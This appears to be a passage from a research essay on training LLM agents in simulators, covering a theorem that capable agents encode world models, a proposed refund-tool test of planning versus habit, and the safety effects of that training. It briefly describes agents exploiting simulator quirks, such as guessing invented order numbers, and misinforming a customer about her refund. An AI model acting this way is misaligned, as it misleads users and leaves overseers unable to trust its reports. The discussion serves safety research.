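The proof extracts the model by offering the agent choices. To adapt the idea to a shop, suppose an agent can file returns repeatedly and can meet its goal in either of two ways: at most $k$ of the next 50 returns succeed, or more than $k$ do. Its first action must commit it to one of these, and a competent agent picks the likelier one. If its choice switches at around $k = 45$, it is acting as if about 90% of returns succeed. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole model from the agent's choices alone.

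Let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads to a certain next state, and $\hat{P}$ the recovered one. Let $n$ be the depth of the goals, meaning the largest number of subgoals the agent can handle in sequence. Let $\delta$ be its failure rate relative to the best possible agent, so that with $\delta = 0.1$ it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best agent would. Then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

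For $P = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.15 at depth 10 and 0.06 at depth 50. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one on goals of depth 1,000 must be accurate to within about 0.04. But for a rare event with $P = 0.01$, the bound at depth 50 is 0.02, twice the probability itself, so a competent agent may not know that the event can happen.

The result depends on long goals, because Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for goals that end with its first action without encoding anything about the environment's probabilities.

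It is doubtful that simulated training meets the theorem's assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. In the shop, a customer can return a bottle only once, and no sequence of tool calls reverses it.
- The environment's rules stay the same. Websites and shop rules change.
- The agent sees the full state. The shop agent sees only the tools' responses, never the database.
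- The agent always chooses the same action in the same situation. Language models usually sample their actions.
- The agent does nearly as well as possible on a rich set of goals in one environment. Simulated training usually provides a few goals in each of many environments, and the agents in these experiments still fail many of their tasks.

Some of these gaps may not matter much. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partly hidden states and randomness, and shows that less general agents contain enough information to recover a model. Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the competence assumption, but the method still recovered a model with low average error.

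The last assumption is harder to satisfy. One could treat all the simulated environments as a single large one, with the tool descriptions as part of the state, but this violates the first assumption because the agent can't travel from one shop to another. Also, the model recovered from an agent that became good at every goal in a simulated shop would describe the simulated shop, including any errors, such as accepting invented order numbers.

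*Qwen-AgentWorld* cites Richens and colleagues as showing that general-purpose agents need world models. Their theorem supports this for agents that meet its conditions, but it doesn't show that training in simulation produces such agents. Richens and colleagues also stress that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

### A refund tool that changes its rules

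A direct test would change the environment after training and tell the agent about the change only in writing. Suppose that in training, the return tool always sent refunds to the customer's original payment method. The shop then changes the rule so that refunds above $50 arrive as store credit unless the call includes an approval code from a second tool, and it updates the return tool's description to match. The agent has always had the second tool but never needed it. The return tool's output is "return requested" in either case, so no error message warns the agent.

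Mei Davis wants $54.04 back on her card. A planner predicts that the usual tool call would give her store credit instead, so it gets an approval code first. An agent with a habit-like policy files the return as it always has and wrongly tells her that the money will go to her card.

Psychologists use a similar test on animals. They train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unappealing, and see whether the rat still presses. Moderately trained rats press less, while heavily trained ones tend to keep pressing. If agents are similar, long training in a single simulated shop would be most likely to produce a habit.

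The agent could also be getting the code simply in reaction to the words "approval code". A third condition, in which the customer has asked for store credit, helps to rule this out.

| Description | Customer wants | Planner | Habit | Reacts to the new wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Refund to card | Files the return | Files the return | Files the return |
| New | Refund to card | Gets a code, then files | Files the return | Gets a code, then files |
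| New | Store credit | Files the return | Files the return | Gets a code, then files |

The tool's description should state what the tool does, not what the agent should do. Otherwise the test would measure only whether the agent follows instructions.

Even an agent that gets all three right may not be planning. The policy reads the description as part of its input, so a model-free agent that has practised with thousands of descriptions could learn to respond to them correctly without predicting anything. Researchers could test this further by preventing the agent from writing its reasoning before it acts. If it then reverts to the old call, it was probably working out the consequences in that text.

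A failure has several possible explanations too. The agent may have overlooked one line in a long prompt. It may plan with an outdated model in which every refund still goes to the card, and so behave just as an agent acting from habit would. Or it may have learned to ignore descriptions because the simulator often contradicted them. Asking a copy of the agent what the call will return would help distinguish these cases. If the copy predicts store credit but the agent files the return anyway, the agent has the right model but doesn't use it. Running the test on the agent as it was before training would show whether training caused the failure.

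Some existing results are relevant, but none can replace the test. The Simia agent's performance collapsed on an unfamiliar benchmark, as one would expect if it had learned narrow habits, but the change of format may explain the collapse. Misleading tool information badly hurt the models in AgentRobustBench, so they clearly do respond to tool descriptions.

The result probably depends on how varied the training was. An agent that always sees the same description can ignore it without doing worse, but when an agent trains on thousands of different tools, the description is often its only guide to what a tool does. Researchers could train one agent in a single simulated shop and another in many, with the same number of updates, and run the test on both.

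An agent that kept its simulator could adapt without retraining. Once the developer put the new description in the simulator's prompt, the agent's next lookahead could predict store credit.

### What the answers imply for risk

An agent that no longer has its simulator has no separate system for exploring long chains of actions. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer who worries about agents searching far ahead for unexpected ways to reach a goal, although the agent can still look ahead in its own reasoning. The agent also keeps what it learned from the simulator's mistakes. If it learned to guess order numbers, it guesses them in the real shop, and the developer has no record of a wrong prediction to explain why.

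Training in a real environment has a similar drawback, since every environment, including test software, has quirks that an agent can turn into habits. A short period of real training can correct some habits, as it seems to have done for DreamGym on WebShop. But it corrects only those that show up during that period, and a rare but serious mistake may never occur in a few thousand steps.

Keeping the simulator makes its errors easier to find, because a developer can compare each prediction with what then happened. Van Hasselt and colleagues' argument that such errors correct themselves applies only when the agent can recover from a mistake. If WebDreamer predicts that a button will open a preview but the button places an order, the agent observes the error only after the order has been placed. A developer could require the agent to ask a person before any action that the simulator predicts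 to be irreversible, but this fails when the simulator wrongly predicts that an action is reversible. Lookahead also makes an agent more capable, whatever its goal.

Training in thousands of simulated environments could give an agent a general ability to plan that it keeps without the simulator. This could happen if, as Richens and colleagues suggest, an agent under pressure to do well on many tasks learns a model of its environment, which then helps it with tasks it never practised. Such an agent would be more useful, but it would also be better at carrying out a plan that nobody intended.

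There is little evidence so far that training in simulation improves an agent's planning. Simulated reinforcement learning added little on τ²-Bench, and most of what these agents know about planning probably comes from pretraining. The OpenClaw and controlled-simulation experiments produced larger gains, but benchmark scores can't show whether the agents plan better or have only learned useful routines.

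Richens and colleagues also see a benefit for safety, since people could extract the model from a capable agent and inspect it, and the extracted model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. This is far from practical, and they call for extraction methods that scale better. Their test environment had 20 states, while a shop with 100 orders, each in one of four statuses, has $4^{100}$, or about $10^{60}$. The extracted model may also omit rare events, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

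The strongest safety argument for language-model simulators is that their designers can read and edit them. Ha and Schmidhuber's simulated Doom game predicted lists of numbers, whereas a text simulator responds in ordinary writing. Li and colleagues point out that people can read, edit and verify such predictions. If a designer finds that a simulated shop accepts invented order numbers, they can add a sentence to the simulator's prompt telling it to reject them, then retrain the agent.

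A person can't realistically read all of a simulator's output, though. The simulator in one TRUSTEE run wrote on the order of $10^8$ tokens, perhaps 75 million words, which would take about 5,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A language model could search the text for suspicious responses, but it might overlook the same errors that the simulator makes. Even when a prompt is clear, its effect on the agent may not be. The instruction that search snippets should never give the full answer is easy to understand, but the Qwen team could see what habit it had produced only by counting page visits. Once training is over, editing the simulator's text no longer changes the agent, so the developer has to retrain the agent to change its behavior.
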